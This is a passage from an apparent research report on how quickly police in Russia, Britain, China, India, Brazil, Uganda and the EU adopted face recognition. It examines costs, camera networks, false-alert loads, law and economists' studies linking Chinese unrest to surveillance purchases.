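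About 100 of the cameras are at Howrah station in Kolkata, which around a million people use every day. One of Herta's Indian partners told the reporters that the watchlist held about a million names. No British test has used a list close to that size. In Britain in 2022, NEC's software made one false alarm for every 6,000 people scanned against a list of 10,000. If Herta's software performed the same way, a list 100 times longer would raise the rate to about one in 60, and Howrah alone would produce nearly 17,000 false alerts a day. Railway police can't check that many, so they must be using a much stricter threshold, searching a shorter list or ignoring most alerts. The railway has published no error rates, and passengers have no way to contest a match.

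Much of the money for city systems came from the Nirbhaya Fund, which the government set up after the gang rape and murder of a student in Delhi in 2012. Biometric Update's *Mumbai railways installing 1000s of facial recognition cameras* reports that the fund's largest share, about 29.2 billion rupees (US$350.8 million), went to safe-city projects in eight metropolitan areas. That is more than nine times the budget of the national face search system. Flavia Agnes, a Mumbai lawyer who has handled violence against women for 40 years, told Schmidt and colleagues that she had not come across a case where such surveillance helped identify the accused. She said victims know their attackers in about 95% of rape cases.

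The clearest evidence of live use on the street comes from a protest at Jantar Mantar, Delhi's main protest site, where police put four face recognition units at the entrances and exits in July 2026 to look for wanted criminals and "bad characters" (The Pioneer, *Delhi Police deploy facial recognition system at Jantar Mantar*, 2026). Police told the Supreme Court that in one week the units identified 2,873 people with criminal records (Roy, *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests*). They said the system ignored everyone else and kept no profiles of peaceful protesters.

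That is about 410 people a day, but the police description covers anyone accused of a serious offence, whether or not the police were looking for them. The London police log counts arrests, so the two figures cannot be compared. The Delhi figure leaves out false matches. In 2022 Delhi police said they treated a similarity score of 80% as a positive match, although such a score is not a probability and its meaning differs between algorithms.

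Indian state police forces have built their own systems, mostly for searching stored photographs. Telangana, in the south, introduced face search in 2018. Its officers can now search about 980,000 photographs in 15 seconds, according to Andhrajyothy (2026), a Telugu-language news outlet. Biometric Update's *Indian police adopt facial recognition despite risk of massive data breaches* (2024) reported that police in Jammu and Kashmir used cameras at a highway tunnel to compare drivers and passengers with pictures of militants.

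Other large projects are still being planned. In June 2026 the force that guards India's airports asked for face recognition at all the major ones, starting with six, but had installed none. In October Delhi Police was planning a network of face recognition cameras, according to *Delhi police riot vans, facial recognition cameras raise surveillance questions* (McConvey, 2026). Indian law has done little to slow any of this, because the 2023 data protection act gives the police very broad exemptions.

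### Brazil and Uganda

In Brazil, state governments were the first to adopt live face recognition. Police in Salvador, the capital of Bahia, began using it at the end of 2018, and at Carnival in March 2019 it flagged a murder suspect in fancy dress. A network of Brazilian security researchers counted 151 arrests based on face recognition in four states between March and October that year. About 90% of those whose race was known were Black. In August 2023 the city of São Paulo signed a contract for a network of up to 20,000 cameras, and in February 2025 it put up a screen in the city centre showing a running total of arrests. Brazil's data protection law exempts public security.

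In the southern Brazilian state of Paraná, teachers photograph the class with a phone, and software from the Slovak company Innovatrics marks who is present. It processes up to a million children a day, according to Investigate Europe's *Exporting Surveillance* (2026). The software only has to recognise pupils already enrolled at the school, and the state didn't have to install a camera in every classroom.

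Ugandan President Yoweri Museveni ordered cameras for the capital, Kampala, after gunmen killed a senior police officer in March 2017. In August 2019 the police confirmed that they were buying a safe-city package with face recognition from Huawei for US$126 million, more than five times the median Chinese deal in the export data. In November 2020 security forces put down protests over the arrest of the opposition candidate Bobi Wine, and the police said they had used the cameras and face recognition to help trace suspects. They reported 836 arrests but did not say how many the software had contributed to.

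Uganda took about three and a half years to go from the president's order to using the technology against protesters. Moscow had added facial recognition in months because it already had a camera network, and Uganda had little of one. Beraja and colleagues also cite a 2019 *Wall Street Journal* investigation, which found that Huawei technicians had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents. The alleged spying involved phones and online messages, and Huawei denied the claim.

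### The European Union's ban and its exceptions

Police in the European Union had made little use of live face recognition even before the law restricted it. German federal police tested it at a Berlin station in 2017 and 2018, partly with Herta's software. In January 2020 the interior minister dropped a plan to extend it to 135 stations. Data protection law stopped some smaller projects. Sweden's regulator fined a school in 2019 for taking attendance by face recognition, and a French court struck down pilots at two schools in 2020.

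The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act turned this reluctance into a rule. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned police from identifying people by their faces or other biometric features in public places in real time, except for three purposes:

- Searching for missing people or for victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation.
- Preventing a specific, imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack.
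- Finding suspects in crimes on a fixed list, such as murder, rape and terrorism.

A court or independent authority must normally approve each use beforehand, but in an emergency the police can start first if they apply within 24 hours. They must also register the system in an EU database. Each exception applies only in countries that have passed a law allowing it. Spain, Herta's home country, had passed no such law by July 2026, so its police could not use the system that Herta sells to India. Four legal scholars told Schmidt and colleagues that the eastern railway system and a city-wide one in Ahmedabad would be unlawful inside the EU.

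Despite the ban, police may still search stored images under looser conditions, and the Act doesn't cover national security. The Act also bans companies from building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, as Clearview did.

A French law of May 2023 let police and transport operators use software on camera feeds during the 2024 Paris Olympics to detect eight kinds of event, such as a crowd surge, an abandoned bag or a person in a closed area. It barred facial recognition and other biometric identification. The official evaluation found the software fairly good at spotting people in closed areas but unreliable with abandoned bags. Parliament voted to extend the experiment, which ended in March 2025, but the Constitutional Council struck out the extension that April because it was unrelated to the bill that contained it. The government then added the extension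 to its bill for the 2030 Winter Games.

Hungary expanded police use of face recognition within weeks of the ban. In March 2025 its parliament passed a law that let the authorities prohibit Pride marches and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended a banned event, with fines of up to 200,000 forints (about €500). Critics said this broke the AI Act because attending a march is not one of the listed crimes. Whether it did depends on how quickly the police identify people, because the strict ban covers only live or nearly live identification, and Hungarian police send pictures to a forensic institute for comparison. More than 100,000 people marched in Budapest that June, and the police announced that they would not fine participants.

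The Act also does not stop European companies from exporting systems that EU police may not use. Herta has received more than €3.3 million in EU research funding since 2020, part of it for analysing crowd behaviour. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, wants the EU to ban such exports.

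## How long were the lags, and what caused them?

Police in Britain, Russia, China and Brazil first used live face recognition within five years of the benchmark results of spring 2014. Expanding from a trial to routine use on most of a city's cameras was much harder, and Moscow is the only city where public records show this happened. The best-supported explanation for Moscow's expansion is that one city agency already ran a large, connected camera network and had the money to add computers to it. Weak laws and a government eager to watch its critics probably helped too.

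### The dates side by side

Two of the five milestones have the same date for every country. Programs outscored humans on the benchmark in April 2014, and NIST published its test on millions of mugshots in November 2018, 4.6 years later. The table gives the other three, with the years since April 2014 in brackets. A dagger marks a date based on statements by officials or a supplier.

| Country | First live police use | Most of a city's cameras | Most regions |
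|---|---|---|---|
| United States | January 2001 (13 years before) | not reached | not reached |
| Britain | August 2016 (2.3) | not reached | not reached |
| Russia | June 2017† (3.2) | Moscow, January 2020† (5.8) | October 2023† (9.5) |
| China | 2018 or earlier† (at most 4.7) | not established | not established |
| Brazil | end of 2018 (4.7) | not established | not established |
| Myanmar | December 2020† (6.7) | not established | not established |
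| India | 2024 or earlier (at most 10.7) | not established | not established |

The Moscow date comes from the city's own camera figures, but court files and interviews confirm routine use from 2021. The date for most Russian regions is much less certain because it comes from a supplier's claim. The gaps in the Chinese row reflect a lack of evidence about daily use, so they don't show that Chinese police were slower than Moscow's.

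The Myanmar entry covers 335 cameras with Huawei software in the capital, Naypyitaw, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition CCTV system goes live in Myanmar, prepared in India*. In Britain, only London and South Wales had permanent access to live facial recognition until August 2025, according to The Week's *The ethics behind facial recognition vans and policing*. That was more than 11 years after the benchmark.

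Counting from the ImageNet result of autumn 2012 instead of the 2014 result adds 1.5 years to every lag, and counting from the 2018 NIST test subtracts 4.6. Moscow's lag to city scale is therefore 7.3 years from 2012, 5.8 from 2014 or 1.2 from 2018. Britain's first live use came 3.8 years after the 2012 result, 2.3 years after the 2014 one and 2.3 years before the NIST test. The gaps between countries stay the same whatever the starting point, but the ratios between their lags change. The claimed spread to most Russian regions took about 1.7 times as long as Moscow's rollout when counted from 2014, and four times as long when counted from 2018.

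Police in Britain and the United States started searching stored photographs with hardly any lag, and they didn't have to install cameras to do it. Britain's national search tool went live in 2014, and forces had loaded up to 18 million mugshots by February 2015, according to Statewatch's *UK*. In the United States, a quarter of police departments could run face searches by 2016.

### Software accuracy

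Places with the same software deployed it at different speeds, so accuracy did not set the pace. NtechLab supplied both Moscow and pilot projects in ten other Russian cities, but in 2021 Moscow had 125,000 cameras with recognition and the rest of Russia had just over 5,000.

Moscow didn't wait for proof either. It connected 105,000 cameras without publishing an error rate, two and a half years before the test showing that NEC's software could work on a British street.

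Low accuracy did hold back photo search. British searches more than quadrupled after the national database got a better matching algorithm, though little else had changed. This comparison isolates one cause better than any other, but it involves detectives looking through candidates, so it is weak evidence about street cameras.

### Cameras and the detail they capture

Britain had dense camera coverage long before the software was ready, but its progress was still slow, partly because ordinary security cameras record too little detail.

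Live facial recognition systems typically need 64 to 128 pixels between a person's eyes, according to *Framework for Implementing Passive Live Facial Recognition* (2024), guidance from OSAC, an American body that develops forensic science standards. Adults' eyes are about 64 millimetres apart, so the picture needs 1,000 to 2,000 pixels per metre. The camera maker Axis Communications' *Pixel density based on IEC 62676-4:2014* (2026) gives the usual standard for identifying a person on security video as 250 pixels per metre. At that density there are 16 pixels between the eyes, a quarter of the low end of OSAC's range.

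A common two-megapixel camera, whose picture is 1,920 pixels wide, covers 7.7 metres of pavement at the security standard. At 80 pixels between the eyes, the example OSAC works through, it covers 1.5 metres, so a city would need five cameras where it now has one. The police systems in London and Cardiff accepted 60 and 40 pixels, so the guidance isn't an absolute limit, but even 40 pixels requires two and a half times the detail of the security standard. Cameras for face recognition also have to hang much lower than older ones usually do.

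In the London borough of Barnet, only 15 to 20 of the council's 3,000 cameras were working before a recent upgrade, according to Compare the Cloud's *Barnet Council revives 3,000-camera CCTV estate with edge AI*, a trade article that seems to rely on the supplier's account.

Moscow's cameras were better placed for the software, with many at apartment entrances. By 2018 they covered 90% of the city's residential areas, according to The Moscow Times' *Mass Surveillance in Russia Expands Rapidly Since Ukraine Invasion* (2023).

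### Networks and data centres

Hong Kong is rich and densely policed, but in 2025 its police were only starting to connect more than 20,000 cameras belonging to other government departments. Until then, officers had to visit those departments in person to get footage, according to Biometric Update's *Hong Kong police are integrating CCTV with Beijing's Sharp Eyes project*. The departments said their systems had no face recognition.

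Mainland China had the same problem on a much larger scale. Thousands of agencies bought their equipment separately, and ChinaFile found that awards mentioning shared video platforms increased every year through 2019. Some efforts to connect these systems have succeeded. DW describes a police dashboard in the northern city of Zhangjiakou that records the train seat of a person under watch and takes in photographs from face recognition gates at ski resorts. DW's account shows that police in one city combined several kinds of data, but not how often officers use them.

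Moscow avoided this problem because one department ran the network, an advantage other Russian cities lacked. In 2020, experts estimated that recognition would cost a large city 100 to 110 million roubles (about US$1.3 million to US$1.4 million), more than they thought regional governments could afford, according to Biometric Update. Some regions had too few cameras, and few had a working data centre.

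The federal government later tried to supply the missing computers through a planned data centre in Moscow that would process street video from every region, according to Biometric Update's *Moscow data center to collect face biometrics from video streams nationwide*. In 2025 the government was still developing a national video platform, at a cost of almost 2 billion roubles (US$22.4 million).

The computing load also depends on the site. OSAC recommends analysing 5 to 8 frames a second at a turnstile and 15 to 20 at a busy transport hub. Doubling the frame rate roughly doubles the load, and every extra face in view adds to it. Cameras at doors and gates are therefore cheaper to run, as well as more accurate.

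### What a system costs

Recognition software is a small part of the cost. NtechLab's contract made up about 6% of the recorded cost of software and hardware in Moscow's 2019 rollout. It equalled 1.5% of the city's budget for video surveillance and data centres that year, which The Moscow Times (2019) put at 13.5 billion roubles.

The running costs follow a similar pattern. In 2022 the city planned to spend 23.3 billion roubles over five years on video feeds, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Moscow government plans to spend over €374m on video surveillance* (2022). The outlet also reported that contracts to maintain the analysis software came to about 800 million roubles over two years. Software therefore made up about 8% of the yearly total, at 0.4 billion roubles compared with 4.7 billion for video.

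The Moscow Times found that government agencies across Russia spent 30.7 billion roubles on video storage and 1.2 billion on recognition between 2022 and August 2023. Some spending on recognition servers probably falls under other headings, so the true ratio is likely to be smaller than 26 to 1.

The price per camera depends mainly on how much equipment the buyer already has. IPVM's *Cheap City Surveillance Case Study*, about a project begun in 2010, gives US$10,000 per camera as a common price for a new city system in the United States. The table divides the reported cost of four later projects by their number of cameras. The metro figures come from The Moscow Times' *Moscow Metro to Equip 1,500 Train Cars With Facial Recognition By 2021* (2020) and the road figures from Biometric Update's *Maxima Telecom win $13.5M contract to deploy face biometric cameras*.

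| Project | Cameras | Cost per camera | What the money covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naypyitaw | 335 | US$8,700 | a new system with recognition |
| Moscow roads | 2,000 | US$6,800 | a system that sends video to city servers |
| Moscow metro carriages | about 12,000 | US$1,700 | cameras and software |
| Moscow city network, 2019 | 105,000 | US$540 | servers and software for existing cameras |

The city expected to pay another 4 to 5 billion roubles, four or five times the cost of the first stage, for a data centre to analyse the road cameras' video. The centre may also have been meant to serve other cameras.

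Processing has become cheaper. The Moscow IT chief's 2017 estimate for adding recognition to the whole network works out at about US$1,000 extra per camera per year. *Economics of Analytics*, by the software company Fora Soft, gives a computing cost by 2026 of about US$82 per camera per year on the buyer's own hardware, or US$290 on a rented processor. The two estimates cover different things, but the gap is large enough to suggest a real fall. Cameras that analyse the video themselves can cut the cost further. Biometric Update's *Is edge to cloud the future of facial recognition systems* gives an industry estimate for 800 cameras on a city's public transport of US$400,000 with such cameras and US$720,000 with central servers.

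Britain pays far more per camera because it buys mobile units. Essex Police spent £598,200 on two vans, including cameras, computers and software, or about £300,000 each. For the price of one van, Moscow could have added recognition to several hundred existing cameras.

A shortage of money doesn't explain Britain's slow progress, since the Home Office spent heavily on police computer systems. In 2016 it began a project to replace the Police National Computer and the Police National Database by 2020. When the National Audit Office reviewed the project in *The National Law Enforcement Data Programme*, the new service had still not arrived and the cost had risen by 68% to £1.1 billion. That is more than 20 times what Moscow spent on hardware for face recognition, although the British project covered much more than faces.

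Old systems also used up money meant for new ones. When the UK government extended its biometrics programme to December 2026, the cost rose by £47.8 million. Of that, £34 million went on modernising the existing national biometrics database and £1.2 million on face matching.

Chinese local governments had tighter budgets and looked for savings. Planners in Shawan county, Xinjiang, suggested putting street lights and advertising screens on the camera poles, according to ChinaFile.

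### Photographs of every adult

Police need only a wanted person's photograph to look for that person, but they need photographs of nearly everybody to name a stranger in a crowd.

The British government holds about 58 million passport photographs and 92 million from immigration and visa records, compared with about 20 million police images, according to campaigners quoted in Computing's *UK police use passport, immigration photos in facial recognition without public disclosure*. They objected that the Home Office had let police search the passport and immigration pictures without telling Parliament or the public.

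Russian police routinely use passport photographs. OVD-Info examined the cases of 164 people who learned after a 2021 protest that police had pictures or video of them. Only 16 had been photographed at a police station during an earlier detention, so police must usually have relied on other official pictures.

All four countries had the photographs they needed. China has a national identity card system, for example, and most Americans' faces are in some government database. The collections therefore can't explain why some countries moved faster, but they do affect what police can do with the technology. Moscow's police could identify protesters with no criminal record, whereas London's live watchlist contains fewer than 19,000 people.

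### Staff to answer the alerts

OSAC warns that a badly planned system may need a "prohibitively high" number of people to respond to alerts. Moscow's network, for example, has 105,000 cameras. If each captured 2,000 faces a day, the load that a Chinese tender specified, the system would check 210 million faces daily. At one false alarm per 6,000 faces, the rate in Britain's 2022 test, officers would receive 35,000 false alerts a day. At the Metropolitan Police's reported rate of about one in 250,000, they would receive 840.

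Strict settings can therefore make a huge network manageable, but the system will miss more wanted people. Moscow has not published its settings or its alert totals, so we don't know how its police cope with the alerts.

In Britain, staffing limits the number of operations. Essex uses about eight people for each deployment, close to the Met's ten or so. Most are there to stop people rather than to dismiss false alerts, which are now rare. Moscow instead sent alerts to the phones of police already working in the metro. The Met chose not to run its fixed cameras in Croydon all day, so its staffing costs come partly from its own policy.

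### Law and politics

Weak law alone did not produce fast deployment. According to Human Rights Watch's *Russia* (2021), Russia had no rules on face recognition outside banking. This was true in both Moscow and the regions, but only Moscow deployed the technology quickly.

Strict law doesn't explain most of the delay elsewhere either. In Britain, a pause of nearly two years followed the Bridges ruling, but more than ten years have passed since the first trial at Notting Hill. Most American police departments were never subject to a ban, yet very few are known to use live recognition. The British public isn't hostile either. Home Office research in 2025 found that 64% supported police use of face recognition and 11% opposed it, according to POST, Parliament's research office for science and technology.

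Albert Fox Cahn, founder of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, an American campaign group, disagrees. He told ChinaFile that many countries could afford such surveillance but hold back for legal, political or social reasons, while in China there is "no countervailing price" for monitoring people openly. His claim is hard to test because a police chief who expects a public fight may never propose a system, leaving no record of the decision. Such a chief might fear what happened in Detroit, where the police oversight board banned live use of software the city had already bought.

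### Which explanations survive

The best-supported explanation for the differences in lag is whether one operator ran a connected camera network. This fits the difference between Moscow and the Russian regions, as well as smaller deployments in countries with stronger legal protections: the council networks in North Tyneside and Preston, and the charity-run network in New Orleans. These networks are 500 to 1,000 times smaller than Moscow's, and the New Orleans police paused the alerts after the press revealed them. Public opposition could stop a larger system before it reached city scale.

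The falling price of computing probably explains why Moscow waited from 2017 to 2019 before expanding. Poor accuracy held back photo search and made early street use unreliable, but it doesn't explain the differences between places that bought the same software.

These conclusions rest on a handful of cases, and the likely causes tend to occur together. Moscow had connected cameras, money, compliant courts and a government worried about protests, all to a greater degree than Britain. Because only one city is documented at full scale, comparing cases can't show how much each cause contributed.

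Barnet may eventually help show whether Britain's lag came mainly from missing camera networks or from law and politics. The council now has a modern network of cameras that can analyse their own video, and it operates under British law. If Barnet or a similar borough adds face recognition within a few months, the lack of such networks was probably the main obstacle in Britain. If it leaves the function off for years, law and politics matter more than the Russian comparison suggests.

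## How much did state demand speed things up?

In China, state demand mostly determined which places got face recognition first. Police there signed more contracts with face recognition companies in the three months after local unrest, but by a rough calculation unrest accounts for only 5% to 10% of those contracts. Governments probably saved more time by building connected camera networks before the software worked. Police contracts also helped Chinese companies develop more products, though nobody has shown that this made the technology accurate sooner.

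### What the economists counted

Most of the evidence comes from the economists who also compiled the surveillance export data. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines three sets of Chinese records.

- Unrest: 9,267 protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020. They come from GDELT, a database that uses software to extract events from news reports around the world.
- Purchases: 2,997,105 government contracts from 2013 to 2019. The economists matched the winners against a list of 7,837 Chinese companies that make face recognition. They found 28,023 contracts from police and other security bodies, shared among 1,095 of the companies.
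- Software: the new products and major upgrades that these companies registered with the industry ministry. As a check, the economists found all 103 releases that Megvii listed in its share prospectus.

They then compared 344 prefectures, the level of government between the province and the county, quarter by quarter. In simplified form, their model is

police contracts next quarter = β × unrest this quarter + place + quarter + controls

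The place term removes lasting differences between prefectures, such as Shanghai's size. The quarter term removes changes that happened across China at the same time, such as cheaper software or a new national programme. β shows whether prefectures with more unrest than usual then bought more than usual, compared with other prefectures over the same period.

When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it normally varies), contracts in the next quarter rose by about 0.20 standard deviations, and purchases of high-resolution cameras rose by 0.42 to 0.44. Contracts were only slightly higher just before the unrest, and the effect faded after one quarter, so police seem to have reacted to unrest more than they prepared for it. A year after buying face recognition, police forces were hiring fewer people, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs.

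### Using the weather as a source of chance

Unrest and camera purchases could rise together for some other reason, such as a property boom that brings both land disputes and the tax revenue to pay for cameras. The economists therefore used changes in unrest that were caused by the weather rather than by officials.

1. They collected 18 daily measures, including rain, thunder, wind and visibility, from 260 weather stations. They also noted whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day.
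2. A statistical procedure called LASSO, which discards weak predictors, chose the combinations that best predicted local unrest. The strongest was thunder on a day of unrest elsewhere.
3. They added up the predicted unrest for each quarter and compared it with police contracts in the next.

If workers in two cities are equally angry about unpaid wages and a storm hits only one city, the resulting difference in unrest is close to random, and so is any difference in police purchases that follows from it. The method works only if weather affects purchases through unrest alone.

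By this method, the rise in contracts was 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, nearly twice the simple estimate. But the result depends on how the data is randomly split. The median estimate over 100 splits was 0.241, so the published figures are on the high side.

The effect is small for a typical prefecture, which is hard to see in these units. One standard deviation of unrest is 18.5 events in a quarter, so the estimates imply one extra police contract for every 14 to 27 extra events. The average prefecture had 2.4 events and signed 1.7 police contracts per quarter, so unrest would account for about 0.1 to 0.2 of those contracts, or 5% to 10%.

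The same calculation for cameras gives a third to nearly half of all purchases, which is hard to believe. A few big cities with many reported events and huge camera orders probably dominate that estimate. Both calculations assume that each extra event has the same effect, so they are only rough estimates.

### Is the weather a fair test?

Other researchers have criticised the use of weather in this kind of study. Mellon's *Rain, rain, go away* reviewed 289 studies and listed 194 ways weather might break the method's main assumption. These side effects are often large enough to overturn published results, according to a summary by the political science website Poliscidata. The World Bank's *Are lightning strikes the new rainfall IV* extends the concern to lightning, which researchers in China have used to study landline telephone coverage. Lightning may also damage cameras and servers, and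 police might then buy replacements for reasons unrelated to protest.

Neighbouring places also share the same weather. *Spurious Weather Effects* (2015) showed by simulation that if local trends also spread across neighbouring areas, standard tests can find a nonexistent effect in up to 99% of cases. The economists calculate their margins of error as if each prefecture were separate evidence, which may make those margins too narrow.

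The researchers have a good answer to part of the criticism. If storms raised police purchases by damaging equipment, they should have done so whether or not people were protesting in another province. But when the researchers tried to predict police contracts from the weather alone, without information about unrest elsewhere, the procedure found nothing useful. The simple comparison, which doesn't use the weather, still shows a rise, so the direction of the effect is fairly secure, though its size is much less certain.

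### Did the purchases reduce unrest?

Beraja and colleagues write that they "cannot directly estimate the effect" of the purchases on later unrest, because police buy most where they expect trouble. Instead, they tested whether places that had already bought more saw a smaller rise in unrest during weather that usually brings it.

Where police had an average number of past contracts, a one-standard-deviation increase in weather favorable to unrest raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Each additional standard deviation of contracts reduced that effect by 0.23, or about a quarter. Where police had bought both software and cameras, the effect fell by more than half. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did contracts between face recognition companies and public bodies such as banks, hospitals and schools.

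According to Dizikes (2023), in *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, an MIT news office article, Martin Beraja concluded that the technology "is effective in chilling unrest". The evidence supports a weaker claim, because the weather is close to random but the stock of contracts is not. A police force that buys a lot of software may also detain more organisers. The basic estimate of a one-quarter reduction is statistically significant only by a loose standard, though it meets the usual one after the economists allow for population.

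The study's records stop in 2020, before the largest recent test, the 2022 demonstrations against pandemic lockdowns. Those grew into open criticism of China's central leadership despite heavy censorship and surveillance. Protests over wages, land and pollution also continue, according to the Peace Research Institute Oslo's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*. This is compatible with the study, which found a smaller protest response to bad conditions, not an end to protest. The political scientist Jennifer Pan told Truex, in *Will AI create permanent dictatorships*, that no new technology favours governments over citizens from the start.

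### What a police contract did for a company

The economists also followed companies before and after their first police contract. They called a contract politically motivated if it came from a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. They acknowledge that nobody recorded the buyers' actual motives.

The economists estimate that companies that won such a contract registered 10.7 more products over the next two years than they would have otherwise. That is a 48.6% increase over the roughly 22 products an average company had registered before its contract. The size of the gain depends on what it is compared with.

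| Comparison, two years after the first contract | All software | For government | For business |
|---|---|---|---|
| With companies that won no contract | 10.7 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Same, using unrest predicted from the weather | 9.3 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| With companies whose first contract, also after unrest, came from another public body | 9.8 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| Same, allowing for company size and contract value | 4.0 | −0.1 | 2.0 |

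None of the figures in the last row is statistically significant. The economists argue that this comparison goes too far, because a contract helps a company partly through its value. They are right that money is a real benefit, but if it explains more than half of the gain, the result mostly shows the effect of large government orders, and a hospital software order of the same size might have done nearly as much. When unrest is predicted from the weather, the gain in the strictest comparison is again about four products, but it is statistically significant.

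An earlier version of the study gave somewhat smaller effects, about three government products and four commercial ones, according to *Autocracy and AI Innovation*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford University research centre on China's economy.

Repression itself did not seem to be important. Police contracts from calm prefectures led to about as much commercial software as contracts from prefectures with unrest, or slightly less. "AI-tocracy" describes a loop in which an autocracy's demand for control spurs innovation and the innovation strengthens the autocracy, but police contracts with no link to unrest also help the industry grow.

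Companies that never won a government contract, but had headquarters in places with unrest, registered 24 more products over two years, more than twice the gain for companies that did win contracts. The economists interpret this as a sign that the benefits spread to other firms. It seems more likely that newspapers report unrest most in large, growing cities, where technology companies are growing too. The weather-based results and the exclusion of companies' home prefectures reduce this problem for the main finding, but don't remove it.

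The export result is based on very few companies. A first contract from the police, compared with one from another public body, raised a company's chance of starting to export by 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points, which the economists describe as a tripling. Yet only 1% of the companies with politically motivated contracts, or about ten at most, exported from 2014 to 2021. The estimated increase can be larger than that 1% only because the calculation gives more weight to companies with many subsidiaries, so it reflects a few conglomerates more than the industry.

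### Police footage as training data

A contract with a city's police may also give a company access to footage from street cameras, which record the same people many times and from different angles. The company can train a matching program on this footage and reuse it in a product that follows shoppers around a store. The founder of a leading Chinese AI company said in 2019 that "Government data are the biggest source of data for AI firms like us."

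Police contracts could help commercial products, because police and commercial software can use the same data, or hurt them, because engineers who work for the police have less time for commercial work. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, measured which effect was stronger. They called a contract data-rich if, by the time it signed, the prefecture had bought more high-resolution cameras per resident than the median.

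Over three years, companies whose first police contract was data-rich released 1.9 more commercial products (20.2%) and 2.9 more government products (51.9%) than those whose first contract was data-poor. Companies with data-poor contracts also increased their commercial output, by about 5.8 products, so footage would explain about a quarter of the commercial growth that followed a data-rich contract.

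In *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State*, comments on an earlier draft, the economist Bombardini (2021) questioned the use of cameras per resident to measure data. If Harbin has 10.6 million people and 100,000 cameras, and Daqing has 2.9 million people and 50,000 cameras, this measure makes Daqing richer in data, although Harbin's cameras would collect far more faces. The published version argues that more cameras per person means more pictures of the same face, which training needs, and reports the same result with total cameras.

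Bombardini also suggested that cities with many cameras might choose companies with better prospects. Companies with data-rich contracts were older and better funded, and had already released more software. The economists found no difference in growth before the contracts. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show what the police expected of each company.

Their data contain no record of any police force handing over footage, so they infer access from the cameras nearby. More companies bid for data-rich contracts, and they offered lower prices, which supports the inference because it suggests the work brought them something besides the fee. Street footage would also be more useful than additional web photographs, because it contains the blurred, angled faces on which the early systems failed.

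### What the records leave out

The 28,023 contracts include more than purchases of face recognition, because the economists counted every security contract won by a company on their list. That makes the total larger than ChinaFile's whole collection of surveillance awards. Camera makers such as Hikvision are on the list, so an order for ordinary cameras could count. The contracts also don't show how often police used the systems. Fewer police recruits and more desk jobs are indirect and rather weak evidence of use, since a force short of money might make the same choice.

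The measure of unrest is also broad. Protests make up only a quarter of the recorded events, while threats, such as threatening a boycott, make up 45%. Censors may suppress some reports, although the economists got similar results for each type of event and similar counts from Radio Free Asia. The study's table of averages implies about 19,800 events, about twice the 9,267 in the text, and the economists do not explain the difference in the article.

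The number of new registrations measures how active companies were, not whether their algorithms improved. The economists call most of the products "micro-inventions". They used a program to sort the products into commercial and government software. In tests, it identified the right type of customer 72% of the time, so some police software was probably counted as commercial. They also can't tell whether face recognition drew talent and money away from other kinds of AI.

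The economists also do not argue that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, or that repression is the main source of its progress in AI.

Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, called the study "excellent and important" in Dizikes's article. The economists have published their data, but no independent re-analysis seems to have appeared since. One would be worthwhile, because when Brodeur et al. (2026) organised checks of 110 economics and political science studies from 2022 and 2023, the more experienced teams found the results less robust.

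### Attacks, tournaments and the pandemic

Governments elsewhere also turned to face recognition after shocks or before large events. Nobody has studied these cases with the same care, so the comparison below uses only dates.

| Event | Already in place | What followed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the United States, September 2001 | software that failed on crowds | Tampa ended its street trial in 2003 | never worked |
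| Killing of a senior police officer in Uganda, March 2017 | few cameras | police used a new system after protests in November 2020 | over 3.5 years |
| Football World Cup in Russia, June 2018 | Moscow's cameras and tested software | about 500 cameras ran the software in several cities | ready in time |
| Pandemic in Moscow, March 2020 | 105,000 cameras with recognition | the city checked that people stayed in quarantine | weeks |
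| Riots in England, summer 2024 | experienced forces, few vans | the government supplied ten more vans | one year |

The delays correlate more closely with what each government already had than with how much it wanted the technology. The September 11 attacks of 2001 created perhaps the strongest demand, but the software of the time could not recognise people in a moving crowd.

Large events set a deadline for deploying surveillance but may lead to little lasting use. Moscow reported fewer recognition cameras after the World Cup than before it, and the special law for the Paris Olympics prohibited the technology.

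The pandemic affected how police used existing systems more than when they got them. Moscow had already finished its expansion, and in Britain the lockdown helped halt live deployments. The economists' data on Chinese contracts end in 2019, so their study can't show whether police there bought more because of the virus.

### Sooner, or only in different places?

The AI-tocracy study can't show that unrest made China as a whole adopt face recognition faster. It controls for the quarter, which removes every nationwide change, including the growth in purchases that a forecaster would most like to explain. If provinces had fixed surveillance budgets and shifted money from calm prefectures to restless ones, the study would find the same effect of unrest even though the country had bought nothing extra.

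Unrest did bring purchases forward in individual prefectures, though. The economists followed contracts for three quarters after the unrest and report that the effect faded, but they do not report that purchases then fell below normal. Some police forces may have bought early what they would have bought anyway by the 2020 Sharp Eyes deadline. In their export study, Beraja and colleagues found a similar link between unrest and purchases across countries.

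National demand is harder to measure, because we can't observe how China would have developed without the camera programmes that began in 2003. Those programmes very likely shortened the time between the software working and its being bought on a large scale, since cities already had cameras, control rooms and officials used to buying them. But other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, also signed steadily more contracts with face recognition companies after 2013. Falling prices and better software must therefore explain part of the growth.

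State demand probably did less to shorten the research stage, since the main advances of 2014 and 2015 came largely from American companies. Police footage may have helped the Chinese developers that did well in NIST's 2018 tests, but the economists counted products and did not measure accuracy.

Even a government that badly wanted the technology had to wait for the other things deployment required. Moscow, for example, probably waited for cheaper computing between 2017 and 2019.

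## Did text-based video search spread faster than face recognition?

Text-based video search lets an officer type a description, such as "woman in a red hat", and get matching clips. Developers needed about four years to turn the main research result into a product that police could buy, roughly as long as for face recognition. The next step, offering text search on camera networks that police already used, was faster. Suppliers in China and the United States were doing this by the end of 2026, less than two years after the first known sale to police. There is much less evidence of how often officers use it.

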